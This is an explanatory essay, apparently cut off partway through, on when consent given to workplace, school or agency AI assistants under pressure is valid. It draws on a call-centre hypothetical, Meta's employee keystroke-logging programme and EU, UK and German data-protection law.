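# Consent to AI actions given under pressure from an employer, school or public agency

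## Who asks, who answers, and what makes a yes valid

Consent is permission that makes an act acceptable when it would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A doctor may examine a patient who has agreed, and a friend may read a diary if its owner hands it over. Employers, schools and public agencies can now seek this permission through AI assistants, software that displays the request on a screen and then carries out the action, such as recording a meeting, analysing messages, copying a voice or opening an account. The people asked depend on the institution for wages, grades or benefits, so many will agree, including some who would have agreed to almost anything.

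In a hypothetical case, an employee answers calls for a telecoms company, and an AI assistant on her work computer drafts her replies and writes up her notes. The assistant asks whether it may analyse her recorded calls and chats to build a system that imitates how she handles customers, such as how she calms an angry caller or when she offers a refund. The message has Accept and Decline buttons. The week before, her manager told the team that everyone is "encouraged" to accept.

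The case is invented, but British call centres already collect the kind of data it involves. Pannini and Benassi (2026), in *AI Now Scores Every Call, and Workers Cannot See the Rules*, report a November 2025 survey of more than 700 workers. In telecoms and finance, 81.3% of agents worked under constant voice recording, typically with software that rates the sentiment of each conversation.

Employers also have a reason to want the imitation, because much of what an experienced employee knows is hard to put into words and missing from general-purpose AI models. The Straits Times' *Why would you agree to train an AI that replaces you?* (2026) gives the example of Bridgewater Associates, an investment firm that tried using such models to find relevant information in news stories and financial documents. The models were right only about half the time, and better-written instructions did not help.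 When the firm trained a smaller model using its own experts and data, accuracy rose to about 85%.

Meta, the owner of Facebook, initially did not ask its employees for consent. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) describes a programme that logged their keystrokes and mouse movements to teach AI models how people use computers. Staff at first could not opt out. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, and some feared that the data would help build their replacements. Meta suspended it after an engineer found that people across the company could access the collected data, including private conversations. Meta has indicated that taking part will be optional if the programme returns. Staff would then be in roughly the same position as the call-centre employee, formally free to decline something their employer plainly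 wants.

### The parties and what each stands to gain

The assistant is the AI system that asks for consent and would carry out the analysis. The employer is the deployer, which put the assistant to work and decides its instructions. The developer is the company that built the AI model or product the employer uses. The employee is the person asked for consent. The same terms apply in other settings, where "employer" can mean a school or benefits office and "employee" can mean a pupil or claimant.

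Different people hold these roles more often than the term "the user" suggests. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 workers in healthcare, finance and management for *From Tool to Agent*. They point out that the person dealing with a workplace AI system may not be the one who chose how independently it acts, the one who benefits from it or the one who answers for the consequences.

In the call centre, the employer wants the analysis, and the assistant asks for consent because the employer has instructed it to. The manager may believe in the project or may have a target for sign-ups, and the employee cannot tell which. If she accepts, the employer gets a system that could take calls at any hour without being paid her wage. The developer also gains if its contract lets it learn from the results. The Straits Times column lists what workers in her position might hope for, including better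 tools, more interesting work and higher pay, but the assistant promises her none of these in its message. Workers also fear that the employer will use the system to replace them.

The same column argues that workers have leverage because training a custom system requires their consent and active collaboration. This is plausible for Bridgewater's experts, who had to supply their judgement, but much less so for the call-centre employee, whose calls are already on the company's servers. Her refusal protects her only if the employer respects it, by choice or because the law requires it to.

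Outsiders may also benefit from employees' data. *Politicians Scrambling to Ban Companies From Training AI on Your Work Emails* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the collapsed carrier Spirit Airlines sold employee records, internal messages and millions of emails to Google's AI labs for $10 million. The flight attendants' union objected and won an agreement meant to anonymise the data, and a federal judge approved the sale. *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (ABC News, 2026) cites an investigation by three American universities, which found that some common workplace monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other personal data to hundreds of outside data brokers and technology companies without clearly disclosing it. So an employee who thinks she is answering only her employer may be wrong about who will receive her data.

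An employer may be able to find out who refused. The assistant records which button an employee presses, and the employer can presumably look it up unless someone has designed the system to prevent that. Meta's first concession to its staff over keystroke logging had this flaw, because anyone who wanted to opt out entirely had to ask the company and wait for its decision. *Meta backs off tracking workers' keystrokes after they revolt* (Toohey, 2026) describes an internal memo that let employees pause the logging for up to 30 minutes at a time or request an exemption. Hale (2026), in *'We have heard your concerns'*, thought it unlikely that Meta would grant every request for a permanent exemption.

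A call-centre worker has particular reason to worry about her refusal being visible. Union representatives told Pannini and Benassi that sentiment-related scores can change the variable part of pay by up to 40%. Workers reported unexplained drops in their scores, and in some centres they struggled to get a manager to review a bad one. If a worker declined and her score fell the following month, she could not tell whether the drop was a penalty for refusing, meaning any loss that another party imposes because the person said no.

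### What valid consent requires

Pressing Accept signals consent, but a person can press it without giving valid consent. Consent is valid when it makes permissible an action that would otherwise wrong the person. In terms of rights, competent adults can consent to acts that would otherwise violate their rights, according to *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*. A robbery victim who hands over money at gunpoint has also agreed to do so, but the money still belongs to the victim, as Millum points out in *Consent Under Pressure* (2013). The call centre case concerns personal consent, which is the employee's permission over what is her own, such as her voice or private data. Any work authorisation she gives on the company's behalf is separate.

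Medical ethics has worked out the conditions for valid consent in most detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* lists three: the person has the capacity to decide, has enough information and agrees voluntarily. Data protection law adds requirements for the agreement itself. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) quotes the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which requires agreement to be "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" and lets people withdraw it at any time.

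The employee in the call-centre case is a competent adult, so she has the capacity to consent. The requirement that she be informed is harder to meet. People consent to an action as it is described to them, so a yes to "analysing calls to improve our service" would not be a yes to building an imitation of her. She needs to know that the system might one day take calls in her place. Consent must also be specific to each purpose, so the employer needs a second yes if it wants to use the same analysis to rate her performance.

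An employee's yes is revocable if she can take it back with some effect. Pistilli and Trevelin argue that once personal data has gone into training a model, removing its influence is technically hard and may be impossible at scale without retraining the whole model. They add that people may not foresee how a model will use their data. A voice actor may agree to recordings for audiobooks, and the resulting model could then produce political endorsements or hate speech in the same voice. A deployer that can neither delete the imitation nor retrain it without the employee's calls should not tell her she can change her mind later.

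Failures of this sort invalidate a yes even if the person felt relaxed when giving it. The rest of this discussion assumes that the employer has dealt with them: the assistant explains the system accurately, asks for consent for one purpose only, and can remove her contribution if she withdraws. The only remaining question is whether she agreed voluntarily.

### Kinds of pressure

Pressure to accept could reach the employee in at least six ways.

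- An open threat: the manager says that anyone who declines will lose their bonus.
- A hint: the manager remarks that the company will remember who helped.
- An offered benefit: everyone who accepts gets an extra day of leave.
- Fear without any threat: nobody has mentioned consequences, but she suspects that a refusal would count against her at her next review.
- Reluctance to disappoint: she likes her manager, who has put months into the project.
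- Plain need of the job: her rent is due and she has no other offer, so she avoids anything that might put her position at risk.

Part of this list comes from mental healthcare, where staff often try to win a patient's agreement to treatment. *Voluntary in quotation marks* sets out a scheme by Szmukler and Appelbaum that separates persuasion, interpersonal leverage, inducements and threats. Persuasion means rational argument. It is not in the list above because a manager who honestly explains why the project is worth joining gives the employee reasons and leaves the decision with her. Interpersonal leverage means making one's warmth or approval depend on the answer. The scheme covers only what one person does to influence another, so it leaves out fear without a threat and need of the job, which an employee can feel when nobody has done anything to her.

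Such fear can be reasonable. *These cameras are just like the Eye of Sauron* (2026), a study of domestic workers in the UK, quotes a woman who felt unable to refuse her employer's demands even without being threatened herself. She had seen a colleague get slapped after the employer, watching through a camera, saw the colleague on her phone and demanded to check it.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses a milder version, in which a practitioner invites her own patient into a study and he worries that his care will suffer if he declines. If his fear is well founded, or she deliberately caused it, the norm has been to treat his consent as invalid. Many people doubt his consent even if she did nothing to cause the fear, because he cannot be sure that his care won't suffer and she has power over him.

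The manager's "encouraged" might be a hint or ordinary enthusiasm, and the employee has to guess which. Because the scores are opaque and a good part of her variable pay depends on them, she is prudent to treat it as a hint, whatever the manager meant.

People can deliberately use someone's reluctance to disappoint them, even though this pressure looks gentler. *Different forms of informal coercion in psychiatry* reports that some staff drew on the personal relationship almost all the time with patients who had come to trust them, while others thought this wrong. The pressure may also come from someone other than the person asking. Millum describes a 16-year-old who joined an epilepsy study as a healthy volunteer because his mother would be angry if he did not.

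It matters who asks for consent. In *Medical students as human subjects in educational research*, students said they had felt free to decline a study of their own course. They thought it was important that the invitation came from the researcher's office and that the director of their surgery rotation was not involved. One student said that if the director had asked, "I might be a little more inclined to do it." A request from an employer's AI assistant is closer to a request from the director, because the employer writes the assistant's instructions, even though it may feel as neutral as a letter from a research office.

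How badly people need a job affects whether they receive such requests. Wilneida Negrón, research director at the worker-organising nonprofit Coworker, says in the ABC News article that more intrusive data collection tends to be tested on the workers with the least power in the labour market.

A yes given under one of these pressures may or may not be valid. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Short and Standard-Length Consent Forms* tested consent forms for a proposed genetic study. Participants clearly knew they could refuse, but many still felt some pressure to join. Half felt a social duty to take part, and 99% reported high trust in the researchers. The paper argues that such pressures are inevitable and do not all undermine consent. This seems right, since otherwise nobody could validly agree to help someone they trusted. Theories of coercion differ on which pressures make consent invalid.

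School attendance may be compulsory and the person asked to consent may be a child, so they may be unable to leave and their capacity to consent cannot be assumed. A public agency may be the only source of the benefit a claimant lives on, whereas an employee can at least look for another job. *Valid Consent for Genomic Epidemiology in Developing Countries* raises the same concern about medical research in poor countries, where the decision to join a study may not be voluntary if joining is the only way to get clinical care.

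Someone who has to build a request like the one in the call centre, or judge the answer to it, can start by deciding whether the action needs the person's own consent at all and checking what the law presumes about consent given to an employer. The next step is to assess the pressure on the person, including any that comes from people other than the asker, and estimate how much a yes given under that pressure reveals. The third is to make refusal safe and, if individual consent still cannot settle the matter, to find another way to settle it. The last is to choose the assistant's wording and set the rules for what it does after a yes, a no or no reply.

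## Deciding whether the action needs the person's own consent

Suppose the call-centre company also uses an AI assistant to pay its suppliers. The assistant matches an invoice for headsets to an order and shows it to a clerk in accounts, who clicks Approve. This is work authorisation, because the money belongs to the company, which gave the clerk the authority to spend it, and a colleague with the same job could have approved it instead. If her manager told her to approve the invoice, the company has still authorised the payment, because the manager was using the company's authority too.

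A company has no authority over a clerk's voice, medical history or private bank account. A manager can decide that the company wants a copy of her voice for its phone line, but only she can permit the copying. If she says yes because the manager ordered her to, the assistant still doesn't have her consent.

The same distinction applies in a benefits office. An officer who approves a payment acts for the agency, while a claimant who lets the assistant open her bank records is giving access to her own information. Claimants and pupils do not act for the institution, so almost any permission it seeks from them is personal.

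### What pressure can damage in work authorisation

Pressure on the clerk can still do harm, for example by making her review less careful. The company has a person look at invoices because the assistant will sometimes be wrong. If she has 200 to approve by five o'clock, or so many prompts that she has stopped reading them, the company learns very little from her approval.

Pressure also affects whether it is fair to blame her. Suppose the headset supplier turns out to be fake and the money is gone. She bears some of the blame if she had the order records and enough time to check them, but most of it belongs to her manager if the manager told her to approve everything in the queue. A deployer can guard against reviewers being blamed for someone else's decision by logging any instruction next to the approval, with the name of whoever gave it and how long the reviewer had to check.

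A manager's instruction can occasionally invalidate a work authorisation. Many organisations require two signatures on a large payment so that a second person judges it independently. If a manager orders a clerk to give the second signature, only one person has judged the payment, and it breaks the organisation's own rule. A manager who orders a payment to a relative's firm may have no authority over that payment to pass on to the clerk. Neither case involves the clerk's personal rights, and the organisation can fix the problem by having someone with the proper authority review the payment.

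### A short test

A deployer can sort most requests with four questions.

1. Could someone else in the same job give this approval? If so, it is probably work authorisation.
2. If the employee resigned tomorrow, would the thing the assistant wants leave with her? Her voice, health records and private accounts would. The company's mailbox and customer list would stay.
3. Does the action also take something from anyone else, such as a client or a colleague? Her yes does not cover them.
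4. Will the deployer go ahead even if she says no? If so, it should tell her what it is going to do and not ask.

Some parts of an action may need the person's own consent while others do not. The assistant should then ask about each part separately, because a single Approve button makes it hard for an employee to do her job without also giving up something of her own. The consequences of refusing also differ. A company can reasonably discipline a clerk for refusing to process any invoices, but not for refusing to let it use her voice.

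### Three mixed cases

An assistant that sends email in an employee's name needs some permission from both the company and the employee. The company can decide that customers get a reply within an hour and that software writes it. But customers will assume that a message signed with her name came from her, and they will be angry with her if it is wrong or rude. Employers have long put employees' names on form letters, so she has little reason to object to her name on a delivery notice. She has much more reason to object if the message gives a professional opinion or takes a side in a dispute. If she reads each draft and sends it herself, she adopts the words as her own. If the assistant will send messages she has never seen, the company needs her personal consent unless it signs them as coming from the assistant.

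An employee who lets an AI assistant record her call with a client can consent to the recording of her own voice. She can also authorise the recording for the company if her job includes deciding what records it keeps, but she cannot consent for the client. The assistant needs the client's own consent, or the company needs another legal ground for the recording. The same applies to anyone who joins late. If the client refuses, the employee can take notes by hand.

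The hardest case is the one the call-centre employee faces, a model trained on one person's way of working. Her employer can say that it paid for the calls, that it owns the recordings, and that supervisors have always watched good workers and written down what they do. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* describes the factory version of this, Taylorism, in which managers with stopwatches broke skilled work into measurable motions so that they could standardise it and give it to lower-paid workers. Those managers did not need a worker's permission to write a manual, and it is hard to see why a company should need permission to learn from a thousand agents' calls that early refunds calm people down.

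A system that imitates her in particular is different. It copies her phrasing, her timing and perhaps her voice, all of which she would take to her next job, and a regular customer might mistake it for her. Under the second question in the test, it therefore needs her consent. Some systems fall between the manual and the imitation because they are trained mostly on one person but nobody would recognise them as that person. Reasonable people will disagree about whether these need consent. The employer bought her work, but she can fairly answer that she never sold it the means to replace her. A deployer in this position would do better to ask, since asking takes little effort and she may have no way to get the imitation back.

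Pooling recordings from many employees still requires their personal consent, because the recordings include much that is not work. Among the calls of a thousand customer service agents, there will be one from an agent to a school about a sick child. The company may be entitled to use the recordings to learn how refunds are handled, yet have no right to keep that call.

### Requests and notices

A request leaves the decision with the person, whereas a notice tells her about a decision someone else has made. The two can look identical on a screen, but they differ in what the deployer does if she says no.

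*Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) describes Agent Detector, a program that gives employees an honest notice when it finds AI agents they are running on company computers without approval. Once an hour it checks running programs, network connections and the settings files of AI tools, and it never blocks anything. When it finds an agent, it shows the employee a notice that she must acknowledge and records her acknowledgment. The aim is for her to be "informed rather than silently observed". The notice does not request her consent, because the company has already decided to scan.

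An acknowledgement of this kind is useful because it gives her the chance to keep private things off the machine and lets the company show that she knew about the scanning, but it isn't evidence that she agreed to it. A notice also doesn't justify the action it announces, so it can't replace her personal consent if the action requires it.

If a company will record calls whatever its employees answer, "We will start recording calls on Monday" with a button marked "I have read this" is blunter than "May we record your calls?", but more accurate. Some deployers will be tempted to ask the question anyway because it sounds more polite. The company then has a file of yeses that a manager or a court may later mistake for consent. An employee who declines has identified herself as an objector and gained nothing. Once staff have learned that Decline has no effect, they have little reason to believe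 the next request, even if the company means it.

### Meta's Model Capability Initiative

Over several months, Meta's programme for recording its own staff moved between telling employees about the recording and asking their permission, and a yes would have meant something different at each stage.

Meta announced the Model Capability Initiative to its American employees in April 2026. According to Reuters' *Meta to start capturing employee mouse movements, keystrokes for AI training data* (2026), the software recorded mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work-related apps and websites, and took occasional screenshots. Meta's models struggled with ordinary computer tasks, such as choosing from a dropdown menu. A research scientist told colleagues in a memo they could help "simply by doing their daily work". In another memo, chief technology officer Andrew Bosworth described a future in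 which AI agents "primarily do the work" and employees direct and review them. A spokesperson said Meta would use the data only to train models, not to assess anyone's performance. The company was also preparing to lay off 10% of its workforce, starting on 20 May.

Entrepreneur's *‘This Makes Me Super Uncomfortable’* describes a pop-up on work laptops that asked employees and contingent workers to enable the software. The most popular comment under the announcement asked how to opt out, and Bosworth replied that there was "no option to opt out of this on your work provided laptop". After that answer, a click on the pop-up could show only that someone had seen it, because willing and unwilling workers would have left the same record.

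Meta could fairly argue that it didn't need consent to record clicks in a code editor, because it owned the laptops and had monitored activity on them for years, and because such clicks are close to the pooled case above. The argument is much weaker for Gmail, which was also on the list of approved apps. Platformer reports that when employees raised the risk to their health and financial information, Bosworth suggested that anyone with concerns avoid checking personal email on a work computer. That is sensible advice to put in a notice, but it doesn't give Meta permission to keep private information that employees fail to keep off the machine. Some private documents are hard to keep off it when the employer runs the payroll or sponsors the visa.

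On 12 May, flyers calling the programme an "Employee Data Extraction Factory" appeared in several American offices and pointed staff to a petition. The Next Web's *Meta employees protest new mouse-tracking software days before mass layoffs* (2026) describes Meta's framing as "voluntary in spirit but mandatory in practice" for people who used the listed apps. It would be unreasonable to treat employees who did not sign the petition as having agreed, because signing meant putting one's name to a complaint eight days before the company laid people off.

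Staff then learned that the software collected more than they had understood. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says the software drew on more than 200 apps and websites. One employee analysed the log files and concluded it also had access to code changes, web addresses and anything people copied and pasted. She thought this was enough to build "a complete behavioral model of how a knowledge worker does their job". A Meta spokesperson called her conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about her claims. If she was even roughly right, an employee who had willingly agreed in April to help with dropdown menus had agreed to much less than Meta was doing.

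According to the same report, Meta acknowledged that the tool would capture emails and direct messages that colleagues abroad sent to staff in the United States. No American employee could have consented on their behalf. Meta notified these colleagues, but they could avoid being recorded only by not writing to the American staff. Meta also said that it would separate the data from employees' identities, and so could not look up or delete any one person's data. This protects privacy somewhat, but an employee who changed her mind could not have withdrawn the data Meta already had.

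In June Meta relaxed the program, in the memo on 30-minute pauses and exemptions that Toohey described. Tolomia (2026), in *Meta is scaling back its employee keystroke-tracking program after worker backlash*, lists who could get an exemption: remote workers with limited bandwidth, people who regularly handled sensitive information, and people who could not easily keep a laptop plugged in. Not wanting to take part was not on the list. An employee who objected could only pause the recording for half an hour at a time, and would need 16 pauses to cover an eight-hour day. If she did not pause it, she might have agreed to the recording, forgotten about the option or been busy.

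The Next Web's *Meta CTO says employee-tracking data landed ‘where it wasn’t supposed to go’* summarises an interview filmed in late June, in which Bosworth said that Meta had added wider opt-outs a couple of weeks after the launch, including an "infinite pause". This is hard to reconcile with the 30-minute limit in the memo, unless he meant that people could keep pressing the button. He said Meta made the change because it had been gathering too much similar data, and a model learns more from varied examples than from a large volume of similar ones. If so, Meta could perhaps have asked for volunteers from the start and got most of what it needed.

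By then Meta had stopped the programme because of the exposed data. Outlook Business reports that the flaw was discovered on 18 June and that a first attempt to fix it failed. On 22 June Meta announced a pause while it investigated, according to The Next Web's *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears* (2026). WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program* reports from internal documents that the exposure covered 45,000 database tables, including private conversations and performance data. Quartz (2026) reports that, according to one employee, the exposed data also included personal tax and medical records. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had improperly accessed the data, and Bosworth blamed a researcher for putting it in the wrong place.

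Even if an employee had wholeheartedly agreed in April to let a few researchers train a model on her messages, that consent would not have covered letting her colleagues read them. Another employee complained to colleagues that the data "wasn't locked down as originally promised", and anyone willing to take part would have been relying on that promise.

Business Standard reports that the programme was still suspended in mid-September. The petitioners wanted the company to scrap it "entirely, immediately, forever". There appears to have been no news of a restart since. If Meta does bring it back and makes taking part optional, as it has indicated, employees will be able to refuse to be recorded for the first time, so agreeing could count as consent. Whether it did would depend on what employees thought might happen to them if they refused, at a company that had just cut about 8,000 jobs. Their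 consent would also cover only new recordings. Meta has not explained how it used the data it collected between April and June, or whether it trained any models on it.

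## Checking what the law presumes about consent given to an employer

If Meta restarts its programme and makes it optional, a European regulator and an American court would probably interpret an employee's consent differently. The regulator would presume that she had not agreed freely, because she depends on the company, and would expect the company to prove otherwise. The court would usually treat the recording as a term of her job, which she accepted by staying. A deployer should find out which presumption applies before it writes a request, because employees' consent may be legally worthless under the regulator's presumption and unnecessary under the court's.

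Both systems determine only whether the employer may lawfully go ahead. An employer can act lawfully and still wrong the employee, and consent she gave happily can be legally invalid.

### The European rule

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) allows an organisation to use personal data only if it has one of six legal grounds, called lawful bases. Consent is one of them. An employer that relies on consent has to meet the regulation's definition of it, satisfy the article on conditions for consent, and take account of a warning about unequal power.

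Article 4(11) defines consent as free, specific, informed and unambiguous, and given "by a statement or by a clear affirmative action". An employee has therefore not consented if she closes the assistant's message and takes her next call, or if she leaves a pre-ticked box ticked.

Under Article 7, the employer must be able to demonstrate that the employee consented. If it puts the request in a document that deals with other matters, it must keep the request distinct and write it in plain language, so a line deep in an employment contract is not enough. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it, and the employer must tell the employee before she consents that she can withdraw. Withdrawal stops future use but does not make earlier use unlawful.

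The last paragraph of Article 7 covers tied consent, where a party makes a contract or service conditional on permission to use data that the contract does not need. Anyone judging whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of such a condition. The European Data Protection Board (2020), in *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679*, gives the example of a bank that asks customers to let other companies use their payment details for marketing. If customers would lose their account or pay a higher fee for refusing, their consent cannot be free. The Board, which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, thinks tied consent will very rarely be free.

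Recital 43, part of the explanatory text before the articles, says consent should not count as a legal ground where a "clear imbalance" between the two sides makes it unlikely that the person agreed freely. The recital mentions public authorities but not employers. It also presumes that consent is not free if the request bundles purposes that the person could sensibly have accepted or refused separately.

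The European Data Protection Board reads the burden of proof broadly. The employer must show that the employee could have refused, or could later withdraw, without detriment, so a log showing that she pressed Accept is not enough. In one of the Board's examples, an exercise app asks to read a phone's motion sensor, which it does not need in order to work. A user agrees, later withdraws her consent and finds that the app now works only partly. The Board concludes that her consent was never valid and that the company must delete the data it collected. By the same reasoning, an employer that punishes a worker for withdrawing could invalidate the consent she gave months earlier.

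The Board does not, however, see a detriment when someone who withdraws consent loses only a permissible incentive. For example, a shop may send personalised discounts to customers who share their preferences and go back to ordinary discounts for those who withdraw. By the same reasoning, an employer could perhaps offer an extra day of leave to anyone who accepts. A day's leave is easier to turn down than a tenth of one's pay, but the employer would still have to prove that people were free to say no.

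### What regulators say about employees

The European Data Protection Board addresses employers, which Recital 43 does not. It considers it unlikely that an employee could refuse her employer without fearing or facing consequences, and gives workplace cameras and assessment forms as examples. It says the lawful basis for most data processing at work "cannot and should not be the consent of the employees". It makes an exception where there will be "no adverse consequences at all" whether the employee agrees or refuses.

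Its example of such a case is an employer that asks staff in one part of an office whether they mind appearing in the background while a film crew works there. Those who do mind get equivalent desks elsewhere until the crew leaves, and nobody penalises them. Refusal is not secret, since anyone can see who has moved. The consent is free because the employer has no reason to care who refuses, and those who refuse lose only the use of their usual desks for a few days. An employer that has set a sign-up target does have a reason to care.

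The Board was repeating a view that its predecessor, the Article 29 Working Party, set out in a 2017 opinion on data processing at work. wr.no's *The WP29 Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, a law firm's summary, quotes the Working Party as calling employees' consent "highly unlikely to be a legal basis for data processing at work" unless they can refuse without adverse consequences. The Working Party accepted that an employer can sometimes rely on the employment contract or its own legitimate interests, if the processing is strictly necessary.

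The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, took much the same position in its October 2023 guidance on monitoring workers. It advised that consent is rarely appropriate for monitoring, because workers may feel that they have no choice, and that an employer should rely on it only if workers can refuse or withdraw it without a penalty. The regulator also expects employers to tell workers what they monitor and why, and to consult workers or their representatives unless there is a good reason not to.

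German law is more willing to accept an employee's consent. Under section 26(2) of the Federal Data Protection Act, anyone assessing whether consent was free must consider how dependent the employee is and the circumstances in which she agreed. Consent may be free in particular if she gains a legal or economic advantage, or if she and the employer pursue the same interests. The government's explanation of the bill listed being allowed to use company computers privately as an example of an advantage, and an office birthday list and intranet photographs as examples of shared interests. It also noted that people are usually under more pressure before signing an employment contract than afterwards.

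A deployer can check these factors against a particular request, which makes them more useful than a bare presumption. The advantage factor needs care, because a reward gives a worker her own reason to agree, but a large enough one makes it hard to refuse. Shared interest seems the better guide, since an employee who wants the project to succeed for her own sake is less likely to be agreeing out of fear.

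In July 2019 the Greek data protection authority fined PricewaterhouseCoopers Business Solutions, part of the accounting group PwC, €150,000 for asking employees for consent when it should have relied on another legal basis. A complaint had alleged that the company required employees to consent to the use of their personal data. The company used the data to carry out their employment contracts, meet its legal obligations and run the business, and presumably would have kept doing so whatever they answered.

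The authority found that consent was therefore the wrong legal basis, and that the company had misled its staff into thinking their consent was what permitted the processing, without ever telling them the real basis. An employer can thus break the law by asking for consent as a precaution. The company had also asked staff to sign a statement that the data were relevant to their jobs. In the authority's view, this shifted onto them the company's own duty to show that it complied with the law. As well as fining the company, the authority gave it three months to put things right.

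### The other lawful bases

An employer that cannot rely on consent has to meet the requirements of another legal basis. One of the six, protecting someone's life in an emergency, will rarely apply to an AI assistant. The table compares the others.

| Lawful basis | What the employer must show | Example | What the employee can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | She agreed freely to this purpose and can withdraw without loss | Her photograph in a recruitment advert | Refuse, or withdraw at any time |
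| Contract | It cannot perform its contract with her without the data | Bank details for paying her wages | Dispute that the contract needs the data |
| Legal obligation | A law requires it to use the data | Reporting her pay to the tax office | Dispute that the law requires it |
| Public task | It needs the data for an official task that rests on law | A benefits agency running its helpline | Object on grounds specific to her situation |
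| Legitimate interests | It has a real interest, needs the data to pursue it, and her interests do not outweigh it | Checking a sample of calls for quality | Object on grounds specific to her situation |

The European Data Protection Board interprets the contract basis strictly. There must be a direct and objective link between the data and carrying out the contract with that individual, so an employer cannot rely on this basis just by writing the processing into the contract. Using data to pay wages meets the standard, but using it to build an imitation of an employee does not, because the company can employ her without one.

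That leaves legitimate interests as the most likely legal basis for most workplace AI. An employer first has to name a lawful and real interest, such as shorter waiting times for customers. It then has to show that it needs the data and that nothing less intrusive would work as well. Finally, it has to weigh its interest against the employee's, including what she could reasonably expect when she took the job. For health records and other specially protected data, the employer also needs one of the exceptions in Article 9, which do not include legitimate interests.

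Regulators can enforce the rules checked in this second step. In February 2024 the British regulator ordered Serco Leisure and several related trusts to stop using face and fingerprint scans to check the attendance of more than 2,000 employees at 38 leisure centres. Serco had relied on contract and legitimate interests as its legal basis. The regulator found that Serco had not shown why it needed scans when ID cards or fobs could do the job. Staff had no clear way to opt out, and the regulator doubted that they would have felt able to say no.

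### Whether dropping consent leaves the worker with less say

Suppose the call-centre company concludes that it can't rely on consent, deletes the Accept and Decline buttons and sends a notice instead. It now claims a legitimate interest in analysing the calls. An employee who could previously stop the analysis of her calls by declining now has to object and give reasons that arise from her own situation. The employer makes the first decision on her objection and may continue if it has compelling grounds that override her interests. If she disagrees, she can complain to the regulator or sue. The employer can present the change as protecting her from pressure, even though she can no longer stop the analysis simply by declining.

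This is a serious objection to the European approach, and it is strongest for the worker who would have said no. She may have a secure job or not be easy to intimidate, but a rule meant to protect her more anxious colleagues has taken away her power to refuse.

A veto, however, protects only people who dare to use it. If a colleague presses Accept out of fear, the company has her permission, and nobody then asks whether it should have wanted her data. If it relies on legitimate interests instead, the company must justify the analysis for everyone, including those who would never have objected. The European Data Protection Board adds that an employer with consent must still follow the rest of the regulation, and that even willing consent cannot legitimise collecting data that are unnecessary for the purpose and fundamentally unfair to the person.

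An employer can also let staff refuse without using their consent as the lawful basis. It can rely on legitimate interests, tell staff so, and promise to leave out anyone who asks, without requiring a reason. A note in the Board's guidelines refers to the same combination. This would answer most of the objection, as long as the company describes the opt-out accurately and honours it. But the law does not require employers to offer this opt-out, and the workers who most need it have the least power to insist on it.

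The reply also depends on someone testing the employer's justification. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes how six Uber drivers used their right to see their personal data to find out how the company's systems affected their work. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber and its competitor Ola to disclose specified data and explain certain automated decisions. Without such access, a worker may be unable to show that the employer's interests do not outweigh hers, even if she has a good case.

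### The proposed changes to the GDPR

The European Commission proposed amending the GDPR in November 2025 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The accounts by White, Rudl and Cornelißen cited below describe no change to the definition of consent, Article 7 or Recital 43. The proposals matter to employees mainly because they would make it easier for employers to process their data without consent.

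The Commission's draft included a new Article 88c on AI. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) explains that the article named legitimate interests as a possible basis for developing and operating AI systems, unless another law expressly required consent. The employer would still have to balance its interests against the person's, and the person would have an "unconditional right to object". Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) reports that a compromise text of 21 May deleted the article during negotiations between the member states' governments in the Council. On 21 October the governments agreed on a position that restored it as Article 88 bis.

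Critics and supporters disagree about how much the new article would change. The Austrian privacy organisation noyb argues in its statement *AI* that companies would automatically have an overriding interest whenever they trained or used AI. Its founder, Max Schrems, calls this "digital expropriation". Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, reads the text as less sweeping, because many developers already rely on legitimate interests for training and the balancing test would remain as part of the legal basis the article refers to. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, but noyb has a point about how employers would use it. A company could tell its staff that the legislature had already recognised AI development as a legitimate interest, and leave them to dispute whether the company met the other conditions for relying on it.

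The right to object may matter more to an employee than the new article itself. The Council's version refers to the existing right in Article 21, which noyb describes as an opt-out "in specific cases". If the Council's version offers only that, it drops the Commission's most useful concession to workers, which was a right to object without giving reasons and without the employer being able to overrule the objection.

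Health data and other specially protected information would get a narrow exception. Cornelißen explains that such data could appear in training material only incidentally, and a company that found them would have to delete them or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the system's answers. An agent's call to a school about her sick child would test this rule, because the company would first have to notice that it had the call.

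The package might also weaken the access right that the Uber drivers used. The study that Turki reports, by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute, applied the proposed changes to four workplace cases that had ended in enforcement or a successful claim. Under those changes, an employer could resist an access request by arguing that the worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. Ponce Del Castillo warns that a worker whose employer has spied on her illegally might lack the evidence to show it. A trade union institute has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the Council's position would also make it easier to reject requests as unfounded or excessive.

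The Council's text would make it easier to refuse consent, but only on website cookie banners. People could decline with a single click, and a site could not ask again for the same purpose for at least four months. No comparable rule would stop an employer's AI assistant from asking a worker the same question every week.

None of this is law yet. White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the final negotiations cannot begin until the European Parliament agrees on its own position. Rudl (2026), in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, expects it to do so in February 2027. For now, employers should work from the existing text.

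### The American view that a job comes with terms

In almost every American state, employment is "at will", meaning either side may end it at any time for nearly any reason. A company that may dismiss someone for no reason can generally also require her to accept monitoring to keep her job.

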